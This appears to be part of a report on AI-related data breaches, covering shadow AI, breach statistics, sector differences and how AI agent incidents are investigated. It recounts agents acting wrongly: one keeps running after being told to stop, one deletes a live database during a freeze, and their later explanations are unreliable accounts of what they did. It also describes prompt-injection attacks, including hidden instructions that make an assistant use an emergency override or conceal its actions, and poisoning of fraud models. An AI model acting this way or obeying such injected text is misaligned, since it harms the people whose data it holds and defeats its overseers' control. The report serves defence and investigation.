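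People should pay more attention to approval requests if they get fewer of them. The earlier controls make this possible, because an agent that works on a copy of the data and can undo most of its actions needs approval only for the few that are irreversible or affect a live system. Each request should describe the consequence as well as the command. Grigorev saw that the agent was about to run "terraform destroy", which was a reasonable way to remove duplicates. He would probably have stopped it if the request had shown that the command would delete the live course database and its backups.

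## Staff use of AI tools the organization has not approved

An organization can restrict an agent's permissions only if it knows the agent exists. Most lifecycle controls do not apply to shadow AI, because an employee can open a chatbot in a browser or sign up for a free service without going through the organization's design, testing or deployment processes. The organization can still control who has access to its data and, to some extent, whether that data leaves the organization.

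### How the data leaves

Suppose a hospital administrator pastes a patient's discharge letter into a personal chatbot account and asks for a summary. The letter goes to the chatbot company's servers, where it is usually saved in the account's history. The company's terms and the account's settings determine how long the letter is kept, whether the company's staff may read it and whether it may be used to train later models. The hospital has no control over these terms or settings, and it can't search the history for patients' names, delete the letter or require two-factor authentication. The administrator keeps the account and its history after leaving the hospital.

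Connecting an AI tool to a work account can expose much more data than pasting text into the tool. An employee who wants help with e-mail may give an outside service access to a whole mailbox, and the service's access token may keep working long after the employee stops using the service.

In the best-known early case, Samsung's semiconductor division allowed ChatGPT in 2023, and within about 20 days employees had pasted in source code to find errors and the contents of an internal meeting to get notes. Samsung later barred staff from using such tools on its devices. This was not strictly shadow AI, because the division had approved ChatGPT, but it had no software to keep confidential code out of the tool. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have obtained the code.

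Verizon's 2026 breach report found that source code was the most common type of data that employees submitted to unauthorized AI services. The report draws on alerts from data-loss filters, which scan outgoing text and files for confidential material. Penfield (2026) summarizes the results in *Cost of a Data Breach in 2026*, written for Sentra, which sells data security software. The share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and 67% of those users used non-company accounts. These figures imply that about three in ten employees used AI through accounts their employer didn't control.

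### Violation, disclosure and exposure

Using an unapproved tool violates policy, but it may involve no confidential data, as when someone asks a chatbot to reword a public job advertisement. Sending confidential text also discloses it to the provider. Third parties see the text only if something else happens. Someone may steal the employee's chatbot password, or intruders may break into the provider's systems. The employee may also create a public link to the chat, which a search engine could list. If the provider trains a model on the text, parts of it might appear in the model's answers to strangers.

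An employee who sends data to the provider without authority has already caused a breach, and rules on professional secrecy can make it a serious one. But most of the harm people fear depends on someone else reading the text. The employer often can't find out whether that has happened, because the provider holds the logs.

Surveys tend to merge these outcomes. Check Point, which sells security products, asked 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals about AI incidents. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, unauthorized AI use was one of the three incident categories, and 41% reported it. The employee with the job advertisement could therefore count toward the 54% who reported an incident.

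Some shadow AI incidents are serious enough for organizations to hire investigators. Shadow AI Watch reports findings that the forensics firm CyberCX drew from its own incident response work. These findings are better evidence than a survey that the problem is real, but they don't show how common it is, because organizations that noticed nothing don't call a forensics firm.

### What IBM's 43% measures

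The most quoted figure on shadow AI, 43%, comes from the 2026 study of breached organizations by IBM, which sells security products. The figure was 20% the year before. Accounts of the study differ on what the 43% is a share of. Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (2026) gives it as a share of "all security breaches", Cybersecurity Dive as a share of security incidents, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) as a share of the sample.

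ComplexDiscovery's reading is probably right. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) shows that the earlier 20% comes from asking organizations whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Twenty percent said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure, so the figure is a share of organizations, not of incidents. The report also says that shadow AI incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches", which may have caused some of the confusion.

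If the 2026 study used the same question, about 259 of the 602 organizations had at least one incident involving shadow AI. This finding is weaker than the headlines suggest, because an organization could answer yes based on a small incident unrelated to its main breach. As with IBM's figure on access controls, there is also no rate for organizations without a breach to compare it with.

The increase is too large to come only from organizations becoming more certain of their answers. Even if every unsure organization in 2025 had had an incident, that year's total would have been 31%. But each year's study uses a different sample, and ComplexDiscovery points out that the study's design doesn't allow a margin of error. The share of employees who regularly use AI also tripled in Verizon's data, so incidents could have doubled without the average user becoming more careless. The two studies cover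 different companies, though, so their figures can't give a rate of incidents per user.

In the 2026 study, 49% of shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, and in 21% the organization paid a regulatory fine, according to *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026*, a post by Few-Wiegratz (2026) for the risk-management software company SureCloud. "Data loss or compromise" could cover both disclosure to a provider and exposure to third parties, so the study doesn't establish how often outsiders read the data.

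Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, about $400,000 more than the average for all breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's 2025 report put that difference at about $200,000, and also found that organizations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more than those with little or none. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of shadow AI, because a large company with many departments may have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

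### Why a written policy does little

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a survey by Delinea (2026), which sells software that controls what people and machines can access. In the survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents could access, and 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use such tools on work systems.

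The two groups may not work for the same organizations, and "at some point" could mean once. Bypassing approval is also only a policy violation unless the employee gave the tool confidential data, so the 76% isn't the share of employees who have leaked something.

The 99.7% is harder to accept, because other surveys found that policies were far less common. In Delinea's own 2025 survey, 57% of organizations had an acceptable use policy for AI tools. ComplexDiscovery reports that 32% of the breached organizations in IBM's 2026 study had an AI governance policy and another 33% were still developing one. In a 2026 poll of 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, 38% said they had a formal, comprehensive AI policy and 25% said they had none, according to Kiteworks' *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Policy Controls*. Kiteworks sells software for protecting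 data, and ISACA sells training and certificates. Much of the disagreement is probably due to how the questions were worded. A general data policy with a paragraph on AI might count as a policy in Delinea's survey but not as a formal, comprehensive one in ISACA's.

Delinea's survey helps explain why employees ignore the rules. Most knew that they needed formal approval before using AI tools to access company data, so ignorance of the rule wasn't the main problem. Sixty percent had felt pressure to use AI with sensitive information without knowing whether this was allowed. Employees with urgent deadlines may not be able to wait for approval.

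Policies can also be hard to understand. An employee may know that a chatbot needs approval but not whether a customer's complaint counts as confidential. Fintech News Singapore's *Rapid AI Adoption Outpaces Security Policies in Enterprises* describes a survey in which 57% of 492 knowledge workers said their organization's AI policies were unclear, compared with 35% of 292 executives. The survey appears to be the one behind *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) by Okta, which sells identity products for AI agents.

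Above all, a policy doesn't show an organization what its employees paste. In Delinea's survey, only 51% of organizations checked AI access against policy in real time, and fewer than one in five detected in real time their most recent case of access outside an agent's intended scope. Netskope (2026), which sells cloud security software, found that only 7% of organizations enforced their AI rules in real time. Part of the gap could be because checking access may only mean recording it, while enforcing a rule means stopping violations.

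In IBM's 2025 study, only 45% of organizations with an AI governance policy had strict approval processes for new AI tools. Only 37% of organizations had a policy, so this comes to about 17% of the whole sample. The 45% figure fell to 38% in 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the 38% as if it applied to every organization. If IBM again counted only organizations with a policy, the share of all organizations was about 12%.

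### How the controls compare

None of these surveys compares organizations that adopted a control with similar ones that did not. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and for some controls it is only an argument about how they work.

| Control | What it can prevent | What gets past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use by staff who obey it | Staff under pressure; personal devices | Many staff bypass approval rules |
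| Approved alternative | The need for a personal account | Staff who prefer another tool | Fits the reasons staff give, but untested |
| Network blocking | Visits to listed sites from company networks or devices | New sites; phones; personal accounts on permitted sites | Common, but security leaders report blind spots |
| Data-loss filters | Transfers of data they recognize | Reworded text; screenshots; unmonitored devices | Detect real transfers; miss rate unknown |
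| Contract without retention | Later theft of text from the provider | Personal accounts; tools outside the contract | Follows from how storage works, if the provider complies |

A ban is inexpensive and gives an employer grounds for discipline, but it doesn't address the work that led employees to use the tool. They may move that work to their own phones, where the employer sees even less of it. An approved alternative addresses the motive more directly. It would probably work best if it were as good as the free tools and available without a long wait, since Delinea's respondents complained of deadlines. But it wouldn't have prevented Samsung's leaks, because employees there were allowed to use the tool.

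Blocking a web address stops everyone on the company's network from reaching it. Once the organization approves a service, though, it has to leave that address open, and employees may also be able to log in with personal accounts. Some services offer business customers a setting that prevents this. According to Neon Cyber's *Concern to Control*, filtering web addresses was the most common control on staff use of AI, yet 92.9% of the security leaders surveyed reported at least one blind spot. Neon Cyber, which sells security software, recommends another control, disabling copy and paste into prompts. That would block the quickest way to put company data into a prompt, but it would also stop employees from pasting harmless text, and it can't prevent someone from photographing the screen.

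Data-loss filters have the most direct evidence because Verizon's figures come from transfers the filters caught. A filter can look for a fixed pattern, such as a payment card number, or for a label that marks a file as confidential. Source code and meeting notes have no such pattern, so the organization has to label them or give the filter examples. CyberCX recommends cleaning up and labelling the data first, then running filters on the network, each device and the data itself. Filter alerts show that filters detect real transfers, but nobody can count the transfers they miss. Some organizations also set filters to raise an alert without blocking the transfer, so the alert comes after the text has been sent.

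Under a no-retention contract, the provider processes the text and then discards it. The employee still discloses the letter to the provider, but an attacker who breaches the provider a month later won't find it. The contract covers only the accounts and features it names, and most of the AI users in Verizon's data were on accounts outside any company contract. The organization therefore also needs a way to keep employees on the approved account.

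In IBM's 2025 report, AI governance policies were associated with breach costs about $147,000 lower, data protection software with costs about $157,000 lower, and employee training and AI governance technology with costs about $192,000 lower. This rough comparison fits the view that a written policy reduces breach costs less than training or software does. But IBM looked at each factor separately and only at organizations that had already had a breach, so the figures don't show that any of these controls prevents one.

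Before choosing among these controls, an organization needs to find out which AI tools its staff use. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Expense claims can reveal a tool that an employee uses only at home. In IBM's 2026 study, only 29% reported regular audits for unapproved AI.

Employers can control connected tools more tightly than pasted text, because administrators can usually set the company's mail platform to block new connections they haven't approved. Employees can't override that setting the way they can ignore a memo, though they could still copy messages out one at a time.

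## How health, finance, retail and legal services differ

Breaches in health, finance, retail and legal services seem to differ more in their consequences than in how they happen. For example, a nurse, a bank clerk, a shop assistant and a paralegal can all leak a patient's or customer's details by pasting them into the same free chatbot, but different laws protect those details and a different regulator may investigate. Few sources sort breaches of AI systems by sector, so this comparison combines a handful of AI cases with figures on breaches of every kind.

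### Causes and costs

IBM's *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026) attributes 59% of healthcare breaches to malicious attacks, 21% to human error and 20% to IT failure. For finance, Thompson (2026), in *IBM's 2026 data breach report*, gives IBM's figures as 60%, 22% and 18%. This near match is weak evidence that the two sectors are alike. IBM (2026) drew on 602 organizations in 17 industries, an average of about 35 per industry. In a random sample of 35, a share of 59% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the survey could miss a sizable difference between the sectors.

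Some breach figures presented as specific to finance probably describe all industries. Thompson, who works for the IT company Northdoor, also reports that phishing (17%), supplier compromise (15%) and social engineering (13%) were the most common ways into financial firms, but IBM's health sheet lists the same three percentages among its global findings. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* likewise used figures for companies in general, from IBM's 2025 survey, to warn lenders about AI.

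Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger sample, with 1,438 confirmed breaches in health and 1,300 in finance. Software vulnerabilities were the most common way in for both sectors, at 20% in health and 22% in finance, followed by phishing and then stolen logins. Health stands out for staff mistakes, which have been among its leading types of breach for as long as Verizon has kept track. Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity* lists misdelivery, or sending information to the wrong person, among the most common errors, and an AI agent could also make this mistake by picking the wrong recipient.

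Breach costs are easier to tell apart by sector. A breach in health cost $6.64 million on average, the most of any industry, and one in finance cost $6.29 million, compared with $4.99 million across all industries. (IBM's sheet lists health as 25% above the global average, but its dollar figures work out to 33%.) Health's average fell by 11% in a year while finance's rose by 12%, so the gap between them shrank from about $1.8 million to $350,000. A change this large in one year may have more to do with which companies took part in the study than with the sectors. Retail isn't among the five costliest industries listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*.

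The table compares the four sectors. The duties it lists are American, except for the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the causes are based on only a few AI-related cases in each sector.

| Sector | What the AI system typically holds | Who tends to run it | Causes in documented cases | Duty to secure it | Who enforces the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Patient records, insurance details | Often a hospital's supplier | Open database at a supplier | HIPAA's security rule, which requires a risk analysis | The health department's Office for Civil Rights; state attorneys general |
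| Finance | Identity and account data; sometimes the power to make payments | The bank or insurer, with many suppliers | Tokens stolen from a supplier; staff use of an unapproved tool | Safeguards Rule; New York's cybersecurity regulation; DORA | Bank, insurance and securities regulators; the Federal Trade Commission for many other lenders |
| Retail | Chats, recorded calls, addresses, orders | The retailer or a chatbot supplier | Open databases | Consumer protection and privacy law; the card industry's standard | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general; card companies, by contract |
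| Legal services | Many clients' confidential files | A software supplier to law firms | Storage token given to any visitor; code hidden in a document | Professional rules on confidentiality and supervision | State courts and disciplinary bodies for lawyers |

### Health

HIPAA binds hospitals, health insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. A hospital must have a contract that commits each supplier to protecting the data, but the contract doesn't let the hospital see how the supplier has set up its servers. Serviceaide, a supplier to Catholic Health, exposed patients' data through a database that the hospital system had little chance of checking.

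*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) describes larger failures of the same kind that didn't involve AI. In 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills, through a remote-access page that reportedly lacked multifactor authentication. The attack halted billing and payments across the US health system for weeks. In 2023, thieves stole the records of 11 million patients of HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, from an external server.

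However, health may not depend on suppliers more than other sectors do. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 32% of health breaches, 34% of finance breaches and 48% of breaches overall.

Amanna and Shinde knew of no large public breach in health that came from an exploit specific to generative AI. The Serviceaide breach is consistent with this, because the flaw was an open database. The breach at Healthcare Interactive, which makes AI-based software for enrolling people in health benefits, may be as well. *AI-driven medical benefits servicer hit with data breach* (Dissent, 2025) reports that hackers took its customers' Social Security numbers and insurance data, but nobody has established that the AI was involved.

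Amanna and Shinde argue that the central weakness of AI in health is data in use. Software normally has to decrypt a patient's record before a model can process it, so an administrator or intruder with deep enough access to the machine could read it from memory. They propose processors that keep the memory encrypted, and Google Cloud, which employs them both, sells such machines. Encrypted memory does protect against this kind of access, but it would not have stopped either breach they cite, because the intruders had a working login at Change Healthcare and took stored files at HCA.

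HIPAA compliance starts with a risk analysis, which requires an organization to identify where it holds patient data, what could go wrong there, and how likely and harmful that would be. Amanna and Shinde report that the Office for Civil Rights has repeatedly faulted organizations for failing to do one properly, in settlements worth millions of dollars. These settlements don't prove that missing analyses cause most breaches, because investigators usually arrive after a breach, and a missing document is much easier to prove than a badly designed permission. Still, an organization that hasn't listed its AI suppliers can't check how any of them stores patient data.

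### Finance

No breach of a bank's or insurer's own AI system appears to have been publicly confirmed, although one could have been reported without any mention of AI. The closest cases involve staff, suppliers and a demonstrated flaw.

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that someone had processed customers' names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and other information with an AI application it hadn't approved. The bank's parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), called this an "internal incident" in its filing to the US securities regulator. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, calls it the first such filing about a material security incident caused by unauthorized use of an AI tool, and presumes that an employee was trying to save time. The company judged the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, though the bank's operations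 continued and it expected no material financial loss. It didn't disclose which application was involved or how many customers were affected. The data went to an outside provider, but no theft or misuse has been confirmed.

Among suppliers, Salesloft Drift remains the clearest case because its breach exposed the client data of at least one investment adviser. Indico Data, which sells automation software to insurers, is a less certain case. Coverager's *Indico Data discloses security incident* reports that the company concluded in May 2026 that an outsider may have accessed customer information stored online, but does not indicate that the outsider used an AI system to get in.

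Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw demonstrated in a business bank's AI assistant. Text in an invoice or payment reference could make the assistant's reply run an attacker's code in the customer's banking session. The bank fixed the flaw in July 2026, and no victims have been reported. Anyone who can send a bank customer one cent can include a line of text with the payment, so a bank's assistant may read text from strangers even if it never reads email.

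Banks have long had rules for checking models, but these were written to manage model risk rather than prevent security breaches. Model risk is the danger that a bank lends or invests badly because a model gives wrong results or is used for a purpose it doesn't suit. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies issued guidance replacing the OCC's 2011 version. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing before use, independent validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors. It sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies said they would ask the public for information on how banks use these systems.

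The guidance therefore covers a credit-scoring model but not a customer-service chatbot. This omission matters less for breaches than it seems, because validation tests whether a model's output is sound, and a validator could approve a model whose logs sit in an open database. The stronger duties come from data security law. The Safeguards Rule requires financial firms to run a program to protect customer information, and New York requires written policies on data access and handling. Both apply whether or not the software involves AI. Wilson Sonsini expects examiners to ask whether a bank had technical controls against unapproved tools as well as a policy.

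DORA, which has applied since January 2025, deals more directly with suppliers. An EU bank or insurer must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, assess a supplier before signing, and write security requirements into the contract. For services that support critical functions, it must also have the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. EU authorities can oversee the most critical suppliers directly. A register would help a bank quickly check whether it used a product like Drift. But it lists contracts, so it could miss an access token that still works after the contract ends, as seems to have happened to two of Drift's former customers.

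Regulators expect companies to report a breach even when it happened at a supplier. After a breach at Conduent, an outsourcing company, the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance (2026) reminded insurers that they had their own duty to report breaches, and urged them to make sure Conduent had told their members. This breach didn't involve AI, but the same duty would apply if the supplier ran a chatbot.

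Finance also sees more attacks that change a model's decision than the other sectors do. An attacker can profit this way without stealing any data, for instance by getting a fraudulent payment past a filter. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts published research into 17 types of attack across training, deployment and operation. In one, the attacker mislabels examples of fraud so that a detection model learns to miss them. In another, the attacker alters a model's verdict by making small changes to a company's accounts that leave the totals in agreement. The survey excludes studies of conventional security that have no learning component, so it can't be used to compare these attacks with stolen passwords. It covers attacks that researchers have demonstrated or analysed, and it is more useful to a bank that builds its own fraud model than to one that rents an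 assistant.

### Retail

A retailer's chatbot may serve millions of customers, most with simple requests. Each conversation is less sensitive than a medical record, but there are many of them, and customers type whatever they like. The databases Fowler found held about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services.

Card details are the retailer's most regulated data. The card companies' security standard, which binds retailers by contract, forbids them from keeping a card's security code once a payment has gone through. Retailers can easily follow this rule on a payment page, where the code has its own box. In a chat or a recorded call, a customer may give the code in the middle of a sentence, and the software must recognize and remove it before saving the text. Fowler doesn't list card data among the details he saw, so the Sears case doesn't show how often this removal fails.

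Thin profit margins could explain weak security in retail, since they leave shops less to spend on protecting chat logs. This explanation is plausible but untested, and requiring a password on a database costs almost nothing.

Retailers can also face claims over a chatbot that has leaked no data. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an insurance report in which 5% of web privacy claims involved chatbots. Customers argued under a 1969 Florida wiretapping law that the chatbot's supplier had intercepted their conversation with the shop, and that the opening message should have told them it was being recorded. A security control wouldn't prevent such a claim, but a clear notice or keeping fewer conversations might.

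### Legal services

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything about a client's case, including facts that would be harmless in a shop's database. Merely revealing that someone has consulted a divorce lawyer or a bankruptcy specialist may be damaging. A law firm also holds files for clients who compete with one another or are suing one another's partners, so it may have to keep files from some of its own staff, and a leak inside the firm can be a breach even if nothing reaches an outsider.

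The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users' input, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The association warns that such a tool could reveal one client's information in work for another, even if only the firm's own lawyers use it. Lawyers must also understand how a tool handles data, supervise the staff who use it and vet the supplier. The association's opinions are advisory, and each state disciplines its own lawyers.

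The opinion's consent rule covers tools that learn from client data, but a tool that never trained on such data could still have had the flaws found at Filevine and vLex. The duty to vet suppliers is more relevant to these flaws, though a small firm that asked Filevine about its security would probably have received accurate and reassuring answers about regular penetration tests. Both cases are demonstrated flaws with no known victims, so they provide little evidence of how often law firms' clients are harmed.

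Better figures are hard to get because statistics seldom list law firms separately. Verizon generally sorts victims by the first two digits of a standard industry code, which groups lawyers with accountants, engineers and other professionals.

### Why strict notification law makes a sector look worse

Differences in reporting rules affect which breaches appear in public counts. Suppose a hospital and a repair company make the same mistake, and each one's chatbot exposes a thousand people's conversations. The hospital's chats mention symptoms, so HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes every reported breach that affects 500 people or more, including the hospital's. The repair company's chats contain names, addresses and complaints about dishwashers. Many US states don't require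 a company to notify anyone when that combination alone is exposed, so the repair company's breach doesn't appear in the public count.

Verizon's data fit this explanation. In health, 96% of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance. Hospitals probably suffer more failed attacks and interruptions than this suggests, and much of what is known about their incidents likely comes from breach notices. Verizon warns that reporting rules and outside scrutiny affect comparisons between industries. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because the share is also 96% in education, which has no federal notification rule like HIPAA's.

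IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) covers the incidents that IBM's response team handled in 2025, so its count doesn't depend on legal notices. Finance and insurance made up 27% of those incidents. In Verizon's data, finance accounts for only about 6% of confirmed breaches, slightly fewer than health. IBM's caseload has its own bias, since large banks can afford to hire a response team and small clinics often can't.

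Official records also rarely show whether a breach involved AI. The health department's portal lists the type of breach and where the data was, such as a network server or e-mail, but has no category for AI systems. State portals can be just as brief. Cyber Daily's *US fintech firm OpenAI is using for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT* (2026) found that Maine's entry for an incident at the financial technology company Plaid, which affected 294 people, described it only as "inadvertent disclosure". That incident wasn't an AI breach, but an entry for one could read the same. CB Financial Services' filing is a rare exception because it mentions AI, though as a tool that an insider used without permission. Nobody can work out from these portals what share of a sector's breaches involved AI.

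### What carries over between sectors

Mostly the same controls would have stopped the documented cases in all four sectors. A database should refuse connections without a password whether it holds prescriptions or repair bookings, and a server should check that each request is authorized for the record involved. Access tokens with narrow permissions, a list of suppliers and early deletion of data also work in every sector. The sectors also have much of the same data to protect. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that customers' personal information was the most commonly compromised type of data in IBM's survey, appearing in 52% of breaches.

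Sectors differ in where they should limit an AI assistant's access. In law, the natural boundary is the client's matter. If a lawyer is working on Anna's lawsuit, the assistant should search only the files for that lawsuit, using a token that opens nothing else. With that limit, Filevine's page would have exposed one matter instead of everything the law firm kept in the store. But lawyers could no longer ask the assistant how the firm handled a similar case for another client, unless the firm first prepared a collection of documents that everyone may see.

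For an agent that makes payments, the boundary is an amount of money. A bank might let the agent pay up to $500 at a time to recipients the customer has used before, and require a person to approve anything else. The bank also needs a daily limit, because an agent that can't send $50,000 at once could send $500 a hundred times. With a daily limit of $2,000, a mistake or a successful attack costs at most $2,000 a day. Ordinary payment software can enforce both limits without evaluating the reason for a payment.

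Hospitals need exceptions to their access rules for emergencies. Letting only a patient's own doctors open a record could delay treatment when the patient arrives unconscious at another ward. HIPAA therefore requires a procedure for emergency access, and many hospitals let staff override the limit if they give a reason, which someone reviews later. An AI assistant rarely needs to use the override itself. If it could, an attacker might hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the assistant to use the override and what reason to give.

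## How breaches are detected, investigated and reported

If a hidden instruction made an AI assistant open a patient's record, the hospital would have to notice the breach, then cut off the assistant's access, save the evidence, work out what happened and why, fix the weakness, and tell the patient and the authorities. Any computer breach calls for these steps, but they are harder with an AI system because a model may act differently each time it gets the same task, and the text that led it to act may disappear when the session ends.

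### Noticing a breach and cutting off access

Many organizations learn of a breach from an outsider. Paradox.ai, Transformco and McKinsey each heard from the researchers who had found the flaw. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Having someone check an inbox for security reports every few hours is therefore a cheap way to detect breaches. Automated alarms catch other cases, such as an agent that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server, but someone has to check each alarm, and staff who get hundreds a day may stop looking closely.

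Containment should not depend on the model, since an agent may keep running after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did. The responder should revoke the agent's access tokens and refresh tokens, end any open sessions and stop other agents that use the same credentials.

Responders should copy an agent's conversation, files and settings before restarting it or erasing its machine. The owner of Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency agent, could explain the agent's mistaken transfer because he still had its records.

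An agent can detect and clean up some breaches itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which developers write response rules in plain language. Under one example rule, the agent checks after running code whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In the researchers' own tests on three kinds of agent, detection succeeded more than 90% of the time and clean-up more than 95%.

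The check could limit honest mistakes because it comes straight after the action. But the agent judges its own behaviour, so an attacker who has redirected it might also influence the check. The clean-up also deletes a file that an investigator would want to see, and it can't help if somebody has already downloaded the copy.

### Saving the evidence

An ordinary server log records who connected, when, and what they requested. In an attack like EchoLeak, it might show only that Copilot's interface fetched an image through an approved Microsoft service. To find out why it fetched the image, an investigator needs the e-mail Copilot retrieved and the prompt that contained that e-mail. The table lists the records an AI investigation needs beyond ordinary logs.

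| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Version of the operator's instructions | Whether somebody altered them, as CodeWall said it could have done at McKinsey |
| Full prompt at each step, including summaries of earlier messages | Whether an instruction such as "wait for approval" was still there when the agent acted |
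| Retrieved documents, as they stood at the time | Which outside text the model read |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Identity and permissions behind each call | Whose access made the action possible |
| Approvals, with the text shown to the approver | Whether the person could have known the consequence |

If ten agents log in with the same credentials, the log records what the account did, but not which agent did it or for whom. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organizational records, such as documented safeguards, design changes after launch and how managers approved them. In a case like Replit's, these records could show whether anyone had considered the risk of keeping development and live data in one database.

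Full prompts contain free text like that in the Sears transcripts, so storing them for a long time gives attackers another target. Replacing names with codes only partly solves this because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes still identify the people. But deleting records early can destroy evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion described below by searching old records weeks later, and a 30-day limit might have erased them. A reasonable compromise is to keep tool calls and identities for a year or more and full text for a shorter time, and to suspend all deletion as soon as anyone suspects a breach.

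The investigator uses these records to build a timeline of what the model had read at each step, what it did next and which permission allowed it. The logs should be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can change them. After the Drift intruder deleted the export job, Cloudflare could reconstruct it only because other logs survived.

### Why a model's explanation and a single rerun prove little

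An agent's explanation of why it acted isn't evidence of the cause. A model produces the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next in the conversation, and it has no record of the computation behind its earlier action to consult. The Replit agent's statement that it had panicked fits a conversation in which an angry user has just found a deletion. If Lemkin had suggested that it misread a file name, it might have agreed with that instead. In an attack, a hidden instruction may also have told the model to conceal what it did, as in EchoLeak.

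An investigator can treat the explanation an agent gives after an incident as a lead and check it against the tool log. Notes the agent wrote before it acted are somewhat better evidence, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model.

Rerunning a task once can't establish why an agent failed if the failure happens only some of the time. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one run out of ten, and an investigator suspects a confusing sentence in its instructions. If the investigator removes the sentence and reruns the task once, the database has a 90% chance of surviving even if the sentence had no effect. With the sentence left in, the investigator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. To find out whether the sentence contributes, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often each deletes the database.

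### Ways of finding causes

Engineers draw a fault tree by starting from the harm and working back to the conditions that made it possible. For McHire, the tree would show several ways to get a working login but only one missing permission check, so adding that check would prevent the harm however someone logged in.

Fault trees work well for software that follows fixed rules. They are less useful when a box reads "the model chose to delete the database", because the analyst has no reliable way to break that choice down further. An analyst may also overlook a branch. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius in which language models proposed causes from incident reports. This might fill in missing branches, but it can't show that any of the proposed causes contributed to the incident.

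Systems analysis, which Nancy Leveson of MIT did much to develop, treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on behaviour. The analyst asks which limits should have prevented the event, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why enforcement failed. In the Replit case, the analyst would ask why nothing enforced the freeze, and also how the company came to release an agent that could change live data. This approach is good at finding organizational causes, including in accidents where no component broke. But it tends to produce a long list of failures, and the list alone doesn't show which ones mattered.

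A quicker method, which can cover thousands of runs, is to have experts or models read transcripts and label what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a label doesn't show whether a problem caused the failure or just occurred alongside it. For example, one published set of labels includes agents' failure to verify their work, but its creators found the same lapse in many successful runs.

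Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce, encountered this problem when they analysed a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an online service, but the collection's creators had used that channel in 84.6% of the test cases that could be labelled. The 84.9% figure therefore doesn't show that the channel is unusually dangerous. IBM's figure on missing access controls has a similar weakness.

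Labels can also make a poor method look accurate. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites earlier work in which always blaming the last step of a run matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests.

### Replaying a failure with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should support the claim with an executed counterfactual. The investigator restores the state from just before the failure, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the same agent continue. The investigator might repair an earlier error, present the same sentence as coming from a tool instead of the user, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error into a clean history. The claim gains support if the agent behaves differently than it does when the history is unchanged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp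 would also accept a less demanding method if researchers had checked it against such experiments.

Canale and Soulis used replay to test how well models diagnose failures. They had small agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock corrections in a simulated online shop, and kept 62 runs in which the agent failed consistently. Thirteen models then read each run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. It also did this with the agent's original action, as a comparison condition. The score, called causal repair, is:

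success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

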